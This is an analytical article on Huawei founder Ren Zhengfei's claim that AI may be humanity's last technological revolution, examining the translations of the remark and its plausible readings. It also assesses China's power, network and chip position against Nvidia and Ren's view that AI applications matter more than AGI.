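# Ren Zhengfei on AI as possibly humanity's last technological revolution

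## What Ren Zhengfei said about a last technological revolution

Ren Zhengfei is the founder and chief executive of Huawei, a Chinese company that makes telecommunications equipment, phones and chips for artificial intelligence (AI). In June 2025 he told the People's Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, that AI may be the last technological revolution in human society. People soon quoted the phrase without its context, and by September 2026 other Huawei executives were using it too.

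Ren, 82, still runs Huawei, according to *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026). The company was founded in 1987. It has about 213,000 employees and does business in more than 170 countries and regions, according to *華為任正非：中國發展AI具有兩大基礎優勢*, a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 (2026). Its Ascend AI chips are the main Chinese alternative to those of the American company Nvidia. They matter to China largely because US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and related technology to Huawei and to China. The US barred Huawei from acquiring advanced components in 2019, and further controls in 2022 made it even harder for the company to get advanced chips (Fortune, 2025).

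### The interview of June 2025

The People's Daily ran the question-and-answer interview on its front page on 10 June 2025. Its reporters had met Ren at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. In *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, an annotated translation for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Schneider (2025) takes the front-page placement as a sign of how much China's leaders care about basic research, the subject Ren spent longest on. Ren was in official favour at the time. In February he had taken the seat of honour at Xi Jinping's meeting with the heads of leading technology firms.

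The questions were friendly. In the bilingual text of People's Daily's *The More Open a Country Is* (2025), the reporters begin by telling readers that they sensed an entrepreneur's confidence in Ren. One later question is only a compliment on his inner strength. Another, which Schneider calls a "cringe leading question", invites him to agree that socialism builds the railways that are unprofitable under capitalism, and he does. Ren deflected some of the praise, saying that Huawei received too much of it and that the US had exaggerated the company's achievements. But nobody pressed him on anything or asked him to defend a forecast.

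One question was about a sensitive subject for Huawei. In mid-May the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, had warned companies worldwide that it would treat the use of Ascend chips as a violation. Schneider quotes reporting by the technology news site The Information that a Chinese data centre firm then halted a small order of Huawei chips, and that executives at ByteDance and Tencent, which both have large businesses abroad, worried about attracting Washington's scrutiny. Some of Huawei's most likely customers were therefore nervous in the weeks before the interview. Reassurance from Ren had commercial as well as patriotic value, which seems worth keeping in mind when reading what he said about AI.

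Ren made the remark late in the interview, after exchanges on difficulties, basic research and socialism, when the reporters asked how he saw the prospects of AI. *The more open the country, the more it will drive our progress* (2025), the English version from the Global Times, a newspaper in the People's Daily group, gives his answer in four short sentences. He says that AI may be the last technological revolution, though there might also be nuclear fusion (power from joining light atomic nuclei). He expects AI's development to take decades and centuries, and tells his listeners not to worry, since China has many advantages. The reporters asked which advantages, and he began with the country's young people, its electricity and its networks. Neither he nor the reporters returned to the idea of a "last" revolution. The People's Daily took its headline from a different answer, about openness.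 Schneider notes that media outside the Party put the AI remark in their headlines.

### The wording and its translations

The main clause in Chinese is 人工智能也许是人类社会最后一次技术革命, as quoted in the 21st Century Business Herald (21世纪经济报道) article *华为高层内部万字长文曝光* (2026). The word 也许 means "perhaps", and the English versions all keep it in some form. The phrase 最后一次 means "the last time" or "the last occurrence". The literal claim is therefore that AI comes last in a series of revolutions, not that it is the greatest of them, and a single later revolution would make it false.

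Ren named a candidate for that later revolution in the same remark. How much this weakens his claim depends partly on the translation. Besides the Global Times and Schneider versions, a third English version appears in *Huawei Founder Says U.S. Chip Ban Won’t Hold China Back in AI Race* (2025), from the Chinese business magazine Caixin.

| Translation | The fusion clause | The reassurance |
|---|---|---|
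| Global Times | "though there might also be nuclear fusion in the energy field" | "Don't worry. China also has many advantages." |
| Caixin | "though perhaps nuclear fusion could be another" | "Don't worry, China has many advantages" |
| Schneider | "barring perhaps fusion power" | "No need to worry; China has many advantages" |

Schneider's "barring" makes fusion a plain exception, so AI will be the last revolution unless fusion turns out to be one too. Caixin's "another" is looser. It could mean another revolution still to come, or another *final* revolution, in which case AI and fusion would together be the last. In the Global Times version, Ren adds that he is thinking of "the energy field", and the fusion clause sounds like an afterthought about a separate branch of technology. In all three versions, mentioning fusion partly concedes that there may be one more revolution. 21世纪经济报道 quoted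 only the first half of the statement, which makes the claim look more absolute.

Ren tells people not to worry, but he doesn't say in any of the versions what they might be worried about. In the Global Times text, "Don't worry" is a separate sentence straight after the remark that AI will develop over decades and centuries, so a reader could take it to mean that nobody need fear AI because the change will be slow. Caixin joins the reassurance to China's advantages with a comma, and Schneider does so with a semicolon, which makes the worry that China might lose a race.

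The second interpretation is much better. The Global Times wording, that China *also* has advantages, implies a rival with advantages of its own. The reporters evidently understood Ren this way, since they asked about the advantages next. Two answers later, he said there was no need to worry about "the chip issue" either. The line is therefore poor evidence of whether Ren thinks AI is dangerous.

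### Why "last"?

Ren gave no reason for the claim. In both full translations, the Global Times's and Schneider's, he moves from it to fusion, then the time scale, then China's strengths. He then says that AI depends on ample electricity and advanced networks, and that algorithms are more in the hands of experts on power, coal, infrastructure and medicine than in those of IT specialists. Those remarks concern what AI needs and who will use it, and have no bearing on whether anything comes after it.

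On the day of the interview, the Bulgarian news site Fakti published *Artificial intelligence could become the last technological revolution of humanity* (2025), which attributes to Ren the argument that earlier technologies improved human labour, whereas AI replaces intelligence itself and leaves further progress to machines. This argument would justify the word "last", but it is not in the transcript. The article also quotes Ren as saying that algorithms come from "power engineers, builders, doctors and farmers", but the Global Times and Schneider translations of the passage don't mention farmers. Fakti's text appears to be a free retelling to which someone added an explanation, so anyone who cites Ren for the view that machines will take over invention is probably citing that addition.

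The added argument is an old one. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. New technology would keep arriving, faster than ever, but machines rather than people would invent it.

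If Ren meant something like Good's argument, then "the last technological revolution of human society" is the last one that humans bring about. But the rest of his answer fits that argument badly. He spoke of decades and centuries, whereas Good expected an intelligence explosion. His mention of fusion does not fit well either. Once machines do the inventing, a working fusion plant would be just one of their inventions, and Ren would have no reason to single it out unless he supposed that people would build one before then.

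Another reading of "last" rests on AI's breadth. If AI enters every industry and goes on changing for centuries, then whatever engineers achieve in medicine, materials or transport during that time may seem part of the AI revolution rather than distinct enough to count as a new one. This reading fits the long time scale and what Ren said about coal and power experts. It also explains the exception, since a new source of energy is about the only large advance that would be hard to describe as an application of AI. However, Ren never said this, and the reading makes his claim rather easy to satisfy, because the number of revolutions then depends on how one counts them.

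Alternatively, Ren may have used the phrase for emphasis, to say that AI is very big and that China must not miss it. Most of the textual evidence supports this reading. He hedged the claim, qualified it at once, offered no support and moved on to encouragement. His time scale also looks like a habit of speech, since earlier in the interview he had said that it can take "decades or even centuries" before people recognise the work of theoretical scientists. In an answer about difficulties, he asked whether people who used stone tools could have imagined high-speed trains. If people cannot foresee such distant technology, Ren is not well placed to say which revolution will be the last, and he may not have intended to.

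The transcript best supports reading Ren's remark as emphasis, and the idea of breadth is a reasonable guess at what lay behind it. The only evidence in the transcript that he meant Good's argument is the word "last".

### Before and after the interview

Ren had compared AI with earlier revolutions before, without calling it the last one. *Ren Zhengfei* (Qin, 2024), published by Caixin in November 2024, reports a talk in which Ren called the world's move towards AI unstoppable. He said advances in chips and computing power had brought on an intelligent age, much as Britain's invention of trains, textile machinery and steamships had once produced a turning point. He saw the *application* of AI as the turning point of the present age.

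This comparison is fairly conventional, and it is in tension with the later remark that AI may be the last technological revolution. Other turning points followed steam, so if AI is to the present what steam was to Britain, one would expect something to follow AI too. Both statements do stress use. In 2024 Ren placed the turning point in applying AI, and in 2025 he treated the experts in each industry as the people who mattered. This is another small reason to think he had AI's breadth in mind, rather than Good's self-improving machines, when he used the phrase.

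Five months after the People's Daily interview, Ren sounded much less sure about the future. On 14 November 2025, he met coaches and winners of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a competition for university teams, at a Huawei campus. The Chinese record of the meeting, the ICPC minutes, appeared as *练秋湖畔贝壳图书馆漫谈* (2025). Ren opens by telling the programmers that he is a layman (外行) in their field and feels somewhat lost in the present era. He says that everyone feels the age leaping forward and no one knows what future the technology will have.

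Some of this is an old host's courtesy to young prizewinners. It is still hard to reconcile with a firm belief that AI is the last technological revolution, because Ren said nobody knows the future, but it is consistent with thinking that AI is perhaps the last.

Ren mentioned fusion again at that meeting, this time as an analogy, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei boss Ren Zhengfei’s Latest Remarks on AGI, Quantum, Talent, Compute*, an unofficial translation with a summary. He said that fusion will succeed one day, though nobody knows when, and that countries should keep building power plants in the meantime. Similarly, he said that quantum computing will succeed and AI will go much further, but that neither prospect is a reason to put off today's work. Ren does expect fusion to arrive, so the exception in the People's Daily interview was more than a polite hedge. He also expects working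 quantum computers but did not list them in June as a possible further revolution, which suggests that he had never drawn up such a list with much care.

Huawei came to treat the idea as a company assumption. In September 2026 it released the record of a talk that Guo Ping, chairman of its supervisory board, had given to newly hired graduates. The record appeared on the Xinsheng Community, which Yicai Global's *Huawei Sees AI as Major Growth Opportunity, Supervisory Board Chief Says* (2026) describes as the firm's internal communication platform. The newsletter China Tech Bite published an English translation, and the first takeaway Zhou (2026) lists in *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* is that "Huawei's current assumption" is that AI may be humanity's last technological revolution, and that the company needs to gain an advantage in it.

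Guo used Ren's aside as a premise in an argument about how Huawei should hire and organise itself. According to a Chinese report of the talk by the journalist Li Na, 李 (2026), *华为高层内部万字长文曝光*, he argued that since AI may be the last such revolution and Huawei must win a competitive advantage in it, the company's organisation, processes, capabilities and talent all have to match. The premise is useful to a manager because, if there will be no later revolution, a company that misses this one gets no second chance. In these accounts, at least, Guo offered no more evidence for it than Ren had. He kept the "may" but seems to have dropped Ren's mention of fusion. The subtitle of Zhou's article drops the "may" as well, and says that Guo "called AI humanity's last tech revolution". In the same session, Guo also told the graduates not to dwell too much on grand narratives and to concentrate on the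 work in front of them.

David Wang, Huawei's rotating chairman, addressed the same theme on 17 September 2026 at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference in Shanghai. Gazeta Prawna's *Globalny potentat pokazał plany i prognozy związane z rozwojem sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), a Polish report on the event, attributes to him the view that AI may be the last technological revolution in human history. Judging by the Chinese account in 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), his argument was that AI is changing faster than any technological revolution before it. Wang said that AI agents now work for hours at a stretch and that Huawei expects them to carry out tasks lasting months by 2030. This is a much shorter timescale than the decades and centuries Ren had spoken of fifteen months earlier. But rapid change is not a reason to call a revolution the last one, and Ren had not given a reason either.

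## Why he thinks China has the power, networks and chips for AI

Most of the advantages Ren claimed for China in the People's Daily interview were in AI's physical infrastructure. He said China already had the electricity and the networks, and that its chips were nothing to worry about. Published figures support his claim about electricity but not the one about chips.

### Electricity

AI data centres draw power day and night, so a country that wants many of them needs plenty of generation and a grid that can deliver it. Ren called China's power generation and grids excellent in June 2025. On 20 August 2026, the heads of China Huaneng Group, a large state-owned power company, visited him in Shenzhen. According to Huaneng's paraphrase of his remarks, which the news site 观察者网 republished, he said that China has two important basic advantages in AI, electricity and telecom networks. He did not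 list chips this time. He also said that Huawei and Huaneng had a lot of room to work together on AI, on compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models) and on coordinating the two industries. Ren was talking to a business partner about future business.

China does have an advantage in scale. It used about 10,400 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, more than twice as much as the United States, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). That was over a third of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, a figure from the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The National Bureau of Statistics (2026) reported that larger Chinese firms generated 9,716 TWh in 2025, up 2.2% from 2024.

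For new data centres, growth in the electricity supply matters more than its size, because existing customers already use the existing supply. China's electricity consumption rose by 5% in 2025, or almost 500 TWh. That increase was more than two and a half times the consumption of all US data centres in 2024, which was around 180 TWh according to the IEA (2025). For 2026, the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts growth of 5.5% in China and close to 2% in the US.

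Data centres will account for about half of the growth in American electricity demand to 2030, according to another IEA forecast reported in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, whereas factories and electric cars drive much of the growth in China. Power use by China's information and software services rose by 17% in 2025, according to Huanqiu's *我国年用电量突破10万亿度 在全球单一国家中尚属首次* (2026), but the country's power system was also expanding quickly.

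China had 3.89 billion kilowatts of generating capacity at the end of 2025, 16.1% more than a year earlier, according to Mysteel's *China's installed solar power capacity up 35.4% to 1.20 billion kilowatts* (2026). That is an increase of about 540 gigawatts. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) say in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that China has added the equivalent of the whole US grid since 2011. But well over half of the capacity added in 2025 was solar, which produces nothing at night. This is one reason capacity grew by 16% while the larger firms generated only 2.2% more electricity. A data centre that runs around the clock still needs coal, hydropower, nuclear power or storage, and often a long transmission line.

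In the English text of the ICPC minutes, *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025), Ren calls the entire system of high-voltage direct current transmission, which carries power over long distances with small losses, an original Chinese innovation. This overstates China's role, since Swedish engineers opened a commercial link of this kind to the island of Gotland in 1954. But China has built such lines at higher voltages and over longer distances than anyone else, which is what matters for supplying data centres.

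### Networks

Long power lines carry electricity from western China to the cities of the east. In 2022 the Chinese government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a national programme to build data centres in the west and send the data there instead. Most of the companies and people who need computing are in the east, but the west and north have cheaper land and plenty of wind and sunshine. So the government designated computing hubs in places such as Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, and fibre-optic cables carry data between them and the east. Ren told the People's Daily that the plan can become a reality.

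Light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond, so a data centre 2,000 kilometres away adds roughly 20 milliseconds to a round trip, too little for someone waiting for a chatbot's answer to notice. Large customers are using such distant sites. 21st Century Business Herald's *算力告急！腾讯、阿里、字节、DeepSeek密集出招* (2026) reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Huawei AI cards at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. An industry expert told the newspaper that a centre at Qingyang, in Gansu, installed about 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2025, with ByteDance and Alibaba as its biggest customers.

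At the ICPC meeting in November 2025, a German visitor asked Ren how high a priority AI research was at Huawei. Ren replied that AI was important, but that communications technology, including radio, optical communications, core networks and data communication, mattered most to the company at the moment. He argued that AI has to sense and control things, which will depend on data sent across thousands of kilometres. Unconnected computing centres would be silos, he said, and AI in a silo would not be "real intelligence". Earlier in the meeting he had described health workers scanning herders in Tibet with small ultrasound probes and sending the data over the network to a diagnostic centre in Shenzhen, 3,000 kilometres away, for software to examine.

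This argument works well for using AI at a distance, but it is much weaker for training AI. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so distance quickly slows the work. Epoch AI (2026), which researches trends in AI, notes in its study of Huawei's chip plans that bandwidth per chip falls ninefold when data leaves one of Nvidia's current racks. A national fibre network can bring work to a western data centre, but it cannot easily turn ten scattered data centres into one large training system.

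The four fields Ren listed are Huawei's traditional business, so if AI needs advanced networks everywhere, it needs a great deal of the equipment Huawei sells. That doesn't make him wrong, but he gave no figures when he called China's communications network, which Huawei helped build, the most developed in the world.

### The formula for weaker chips

Ren admits that chips are a weakness. In Schneider's translation, he says Huawei uses mathematics to compensate for physics, "non-Moore's to compensate for Moore's", and cluster computing to compensate for single chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, mainly because engineers keep making them smaller. Huawei needs these workarounds because export controls keep the best machines for printing small transistors out of China. Epoch AI puts the best process in mass production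 at SMIC, the Chinese firm that manufactures for Huawei, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 224 million for the process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

"Mathematics for physics" means finding better algorithms so that the same hardware does more useful work. Ren gave the ICPC visitors an example that somewhat undercuts this idea, because manufacturing held up the use of a new algorithm. A 22-year-old Russian engineer at Huawei had invented an algorithm that might improve the circuits that multiply and add numbers, which is most of what an AI chip does. Huawei has not adopted it. Ren said that after six or seven years, the chip Huawei had designed was still not ready for production, and the company could not just switch to a new structure.

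"Non-Moore" methods raise performance without shrinking the transistors, for example by putting more pieces of silicon into one package or stacking them. Huawei depends heavily on these methods. It plans a fourfold gain in performance between the Ascend 950 of 2026 and the Ascend 970 of late 2028, but Epoch AI expects transistor density to rise by only about 20% in that time, so larger dies and packages will have to supply most of the gain. Huawei is also working on stacking layers of logic circuits, which it calls LogicFolding, but the first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. Nvidia, the leader, can use these methods too, and it intends to stack logic in 2028, with much denser layers.

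The last part, cluster computing, links many chips so that they work as one machine, and it is the part in which Huawei has achieved the most. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, competes with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, except for compute per watt, which is calculated from them. One TFLOPS is a trillion calculations per second, and one PFLOPS is a thousand TFLOPS. Both are measured here in a 16-bit number format common in AI.

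| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
| Compute per chip | 780 TFLOPS | 2,500 TFLOPS | 0.3 times |
| Total compute | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 times |
| Power draw | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 times |
| Compute per watt | 0.54 TFLOPS | 1.24 TFLOPS | 0.4 times |

Each Huawei chip is less than a third as fast as Nvidia's, but Huawei's machine has more than five times as many chips, so it is faster overall, though it uses more electricity. Patel and colleagues give slightly worse ratios for Huawei, with 4.1 times the power draw and 2.5 times the power per unit of compute.

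By a rough calculation, this penalty may matter little to a Chinese buyer. Nvidia's hardware would need about 243 kilowatts to deliver the same 300 PFLOPS, so Huawei's machine draws an extra 316 kilowatts, or about 2.8 million kilowatt-hours over a year of constant running. At the $56 per megawatt-hour that Tom's Hardware gives for some Chinese regions in 2025, the extra power costs about $155,000. If each chip were priced at $20,000, which is Epoch AI's assumption for a newer Ascend model, 384 of them would cost $7.7 million. The extra power would add about 2% of that each year, or about 3% at the 2022 average price of $90.70. Since that expense would be affordable almost anywhere the grid could supply the power, the size of China's electricity supply probably helps Huawei more than the low price does.

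Power can't replace the chips themselves, however. Nvidia would need about 120 of its chips to supply 300 PFLOPS, while Huawei needs 384, so clustering uses more of the chips that China is short of. Patel and colleagues wrote that China faces "silicon constraints" but not power constraints. They also found that the CloudMatrix was much less Chinese than it looked. Taiwan's TSMC had made most of the Ascend 910C's processors, which Huawei obtained through another company despite the sanctions, and Samsung had supplied most of the memory.

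Packing so much into one machine also creates engineering problems. Ren told the ICPC visitors that removing heat is the biggest challenge for chips. An infrastructure strategist at Lenovo told the 21st Century Business Herald that a 256-card system draws about 350 kilowatts and may need a floor that can bear 3.5 tonnes per square metre, more than twice what some current systems require. Operators may have to move the cooling pipes overhead and put the machines on the ground floor.

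### Are chips no worry?

Ren told the People's Daily that there was no need to worry about chips, because stacking and clustering gave computing results that matched the state of the art. Earlier in the same interview he had said that Huawei's single chips were a generation behind those of the US, and Schneider remarks on the contradiction. The two statements are compatible if Ren meant that Huawei lags in single chips but matches the state of the art in whole systems. The CloudMatrix makes the claim about systems at least arguable.

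The evidence on how well such systems perform is mixed. A Huawei research paper reported that the CloudMatrix produced more text per unit of rated compute than a competing Nvidia setup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*. This supports Ren's case, although one Huawei scientist said the paper was meant to build confidence in Chinese chips, and the measure reflects how well software uses the hardware, not how much hardware there is. The result also applies only to running a finished model, which is easier than training a new one. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but went back to Nvidia without completing a training run. An industry source told the 21st Century Business Herald that DeepSeek later trained its V4 model mostly on rented Nvidia chips and used Huawei's mainly to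 run it. Ren's more modest claim in the interview, that Huawei's approach is good enough for practical applications, fits this record much better than "state of the art" does.

He was franker in November 2025, when he told the ICPC visitors that the US had mostly targeted Huawei and that other Chinese companies could still use American tools and chips. As a result, he said, the chips Huawei uses are in many ways "at least one generation behind" those of other Chinese companies. A year later, according to a Chinese translation by the technology site 芯智讯, he told The New York Times that building an advanced chip supply chain is enormously difficult but that he still expected China to succeed.

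The biggest problem for his claim is the quantity of chips, which linking them into clusters does not increase. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so Epoch converts both totals into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at under 4% of Nvidia's total. The estimate is uncertain, partly because it relies on guesses about smuggled memory, but Huawei reaches only 6% even at the most favourable end of the range.

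Memory is currently the tightest limit on China's AI chip production. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply data as fast as they can process it, and Chinese firms are only beginning to make this memory in volume. Epoch expects China's stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Supply should improve after that, but even in Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, less than Nvidia makes today.

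Huawei also trails in comparisons of single chips. Epoch estimates that it will remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, projects that the best US chips will go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times by 2027. It also notes that, on Huawei's own roadmap, the new chip for 2026 is weaker than the best one the company already had.

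China has more AI compute than Huawei's chips alone provide, because Chinese companies also own many Nvidia chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, drawing on Epoch's data, puts China's share of the world's AI compute at around 11%. But that share is measured in gigawatts of power, which overstates the share of countries with less efficient chips.

Ren and Huawei may be stronger than they let on. Schneider suggests that they have a strong incentive to play down their ability to compete. If Washington believes that Huawei is weak, relaxing the export controls looks like a smaller concession, and enforcing them looks less urgent. He contrasts this with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who had been describing Huawei as a formidable rival while asking for permission to sell more chips in China.

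Ren had an incentive to understate Huawei's strength, but the later figures give little sign that he did. Outside estimates rate Huawei's chips lower than he did, when they should be higher if he had been hiding its strength. Epoch describes the H100 as two generations old and finds that the Ascend 950, Huawei's most powerful chip in 2026, delivers about half the H100's performance, so Ren's "one generation behind" was, if anything, too favorable to Huawei. He also had a reason to exaggerate, since nervous customers needed reassurance, and the interview reads as if he had both audiences in mind.

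### The forecast of a compute surplus

At the ICPC meeting, a doctoral student from Princeton asked how Huawei would cope with long-term shortages of computing resources. Ren replied that there would soon be a surplus. Caixin's *Huawei’s Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025) presented his answer as a challenge to worldwide fears of scarcity.

Huawei had announced its next three generations of Ascend chips, so Ren reasoned that the supply would surely arrive. But he said nobody could accurately predict how many chips would be needed or where, or even be sure that demand would grow in a straight line. He concluded that a surplus was inevitable.

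The conclusion doesn't follow, because unpredictable demand may exceed supply or fall short of it, and "nonlinear" growth could just as well be explosive. That is roughly what happened in China. The head of the National Data Administration, quoted in the 21st Century Business Herald, said Chinese users consumed 100 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) a day at the start of 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and over 140 trillion in March 2026. A separate report, by a state research academy and others, put the daily figure at about 500 trillion in June. AI agents are one cause, since a single task can now use hundreds of thousands of tokens.

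By the end of 2026 the largest Chinese companies were short of compute. Tencent spent 166 billion yuan on capital investment in the first nine months of the year, nearly as much as in the previous three years combined, but its president still said that limits on renting and building compute would delay its next model. Alibaba's chief executive expected the shortage to last two more years. DeepSeek restricted its free users in November. Stan reports that supply also tightened that month, when the US moved to restrict remote access to American AI chips through data centres abroad. Huawei had strong demand for its own AI chips and, based on existing orders, expected revenue from them to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

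China does have some surplus computing power, though. The same 21st Century Business Herald article cites industry estimates that the country uses less than 70% of its computing resources overall, and that some new centres run at under 30%. An analyst at the research firm IDC explained that some local centres had bought mid-range and low-end cards that cannot train large models or run demanding agents, and had not hired software teams to get more out of them. Ren was right that people would build compute without knowing who would use it, but wrong, at least a year on, to tell researchers they needn't worry, because most of the idle machines can't do the work they need. He gave no date beyond "the near future", so a general surplus may still come, but it would take either a sharp slowdown in demand or far more good chips than Huawei can currently make.

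## How he sees the competition between the United States and China

Ren says the US is trying to invent more general kinds of AI while China applies AI, and he expects most of the value to come from applying it. He divides the work between model builders and application engineers in much the same way. When he told the Princeton student not to worry about compute, he added that people who build models need not worry about how society will use them either, because application engineers will take care of that.

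### AGI in one country, applications in the other

Ren made this distinction at the ICPC meeting in November 2025. He was answering a coach from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who had asked how long artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take to arrive and what young people should study if it replaced many jobs. AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, while artificial superintelligence (ASI) would far exceed them.

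Ren said the US is exploring AGI and ASI to settle what it means to be human and what future society will look like. He said this will take time but gave no date. China, he said, wants to create value and solve development problems. In the Chinese minutes, he calls this working out 怎么做事, roughly "how to get things done". The official English version uses a more formal phrase, "the adoption of AI in real-world scenarios".

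Ren gave many examples of AI in practical use. Operators on the surface run machines in coal mines 500 to 700 metres underground, using video from the tunnels that software stitches together. Driverless trucks and excavators work in open-pit mines. The ports of Tianjin in China and Chancay in Peru load and stack containers without workers on site. Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai uses a model to examine tissue slices for cancer. When a student from Beijing Jiaotong University asked how to deal with sceptics of his research, Ren steered him towards railway scheduling, since China dispatches more than 10,000 high-speed trains a day. The student objected that he was a computer scientist and planned to work on AI, and Ren answered that monitoring the safety of high-speed trains was AI.

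He presented the mines, furnaces and ports as Huawei's own focus for the next three to five years, so the national strategy he described is very close to his company's. He also recommended it for Indonesia, telling an Indonesian student that the country's most urgent task was to lead in applications, without competing for world leadership in computing power or large models.

### Why he thinks applications matter more

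In the People's Daily interview, Ren had said that algorithms are in the hands of experts on power, coal and medicine. His blast furnace example shows what he probably meant. A model estimates the temperature at each layer of the furnace and predicts how much silicon the molten iron will contain two hours later, and operators then adjust the mix of fuel and ore. Silicon content indicates how hot the furnace is running, so predicting it lets operators burn less extra fuel as a safety margin. A programmer who knew nothing about ironmaking would be unlikely to think of predicting silicon.

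Ren told a professor from Belarus that IT companies will contribute only 2% of the value AI creates, and that the other 98% will come from applications in industries such as driving, mining, steelmaking and health care, according to the English minutes. He gave no source, time period or method for these figures. In the looser Chinese version, the 2% is IT companies' "contribution to humanity" (对人类的贡献) and the 98% is AI's contribution in industry, so the two numbers may not be shares of the same total. They are best read as a way of saying that nearly all of AI's value will come from its use in industry.

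However, a well-known estimate by the American economist William Nordhaus is about the same size. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his working paper, reports his estimate that firms in US business outside farming capture about 2.2% of the total surplus from the new technology they introduce, counting only profits above the normal return on investment and risk. He estimated that these firms keep 7% of the gain in the first year, and that their extra profits then shrink by 20% a year as rivals copy them and patents expire. Their overall share is so low because society goes on benefiting after those profits have faded.

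The resemblance to Ren's 2% is partly a coincidence. Nordhaus separated innovators from everyone else who gains from their work, including consumers who pay lower prices, while Ren separated one industry from all the others. A steelmaker that invented a better way to control its furnaces would be an innovator for Nordhaus but would belong to Ren's 98%.

Nordhaus's result supports Ren's advice to Belarus, since it suggests that a country can gain a great deal from technology that others invented. It doesn't support the idea that invention matters little, because an inventor who keeps 2% of the gain may still have made the other 98% possible. Nor does it suggest that China has a particular advantage, because American mines and hospitals can benefit from American models too.

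Ren's argument depends most on industrial expertise staying scarce. If AGI arrives, it could learn what a furnace engineer knows, or find better ways to run the furnace than any engineer has. The companies that own it could then sell the expertise along with the software and might keep far more than 2%. Ren compared the two countries' goals without considering how China's would be affected if the US achieved its own.

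Ren still values invention. He told the ICPC visitors that universities should make the first breakthroughs and that scientists who worry too much about applications will stop being scientists. In the People's Daily interview, as translated by Schneider, he said that Huawei spends about 60 billion of its 180 billion yuan research budget on basic research, with no performance targets, and that China will never catch up with the US without basic research.

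### The coal and steel example

Ren supported the 98% with two examples, leaving his audience to do the arithmetic. He said AI can improve the precision of coal preparation, the washing and sorting of mined coal, by 0.1%. On 4 billion tonnes of coal, that comes to 4 million tonnes a year. He said it can also raise the smelting capacity of blast furnaces by 1%, which comes to 10 million tonnes a year in a country that makes a billion tonnes of steel.

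The coal calculation assumes that China washes all its coal, which it does not, and that every plant gets the same improvement. It also treats 0.1% more precision as 0.1% more usable coal, although better sorting may make the coal cleaner without producing more of it.

Another problem with the steel calculation is that Ren described the gain in two ways. Early in the meeting he said AI made furnaces 1% more efficient, and later he said it raised their capacity by 1%. Extra capacity is of little use to China, which already makes more steel than it uses and exported over 100 million tonnes in 2024. Greater efficiency would be more useful. If a tonne of steel takes about three quarters of a tonne of coal, using 1% less would save around 7.5 million tonnes of coal a year, again assuming that every furnace achieved the gain.

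These large quantities are worth fairly modest sums. At $100 a tonne, the coal would be worth $400 million. At $450 a tonne, the extra steel would sell for $4.5 billion, before production costs. If the $12 billion that Huawei expected from AI chips in 2026 made up the IT companies' entire 2%, AI would have to be worth $600 billion a year, or roughly 3% of China's economic output. Gains on that scale are conceivable over a decade or two, but the coal and steel examples fall far short of them. However, revenue is only a crude measure of contribution, and Ren was offering two examples out of hundreds.

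### How well the division fits the two countries

China's government emphasises applications. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy, which calls for AI in industry, science, consumer services, public welfare and government. It set targets of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Ren's remarks three months later were close to the government's position.

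But leading Chinese AI companies don't fit his description. In its technical report on V3, published in December 2024, DeepSeek names AGI as its ultimate goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told its annual cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the final aim was ASI. Ren made his comparison less than two months later, and he almost certainly knew of these ambitions, since DeepSeek works with Huawei to adapt its models to Ascend chips. Huawei also wants AI developers as customers. In Zhou's translation of the talk to new graduates, Guo Ping says that Huawei's goal in computing is to become Nvidia and that its advantage lies in helping customers build excellent large models.

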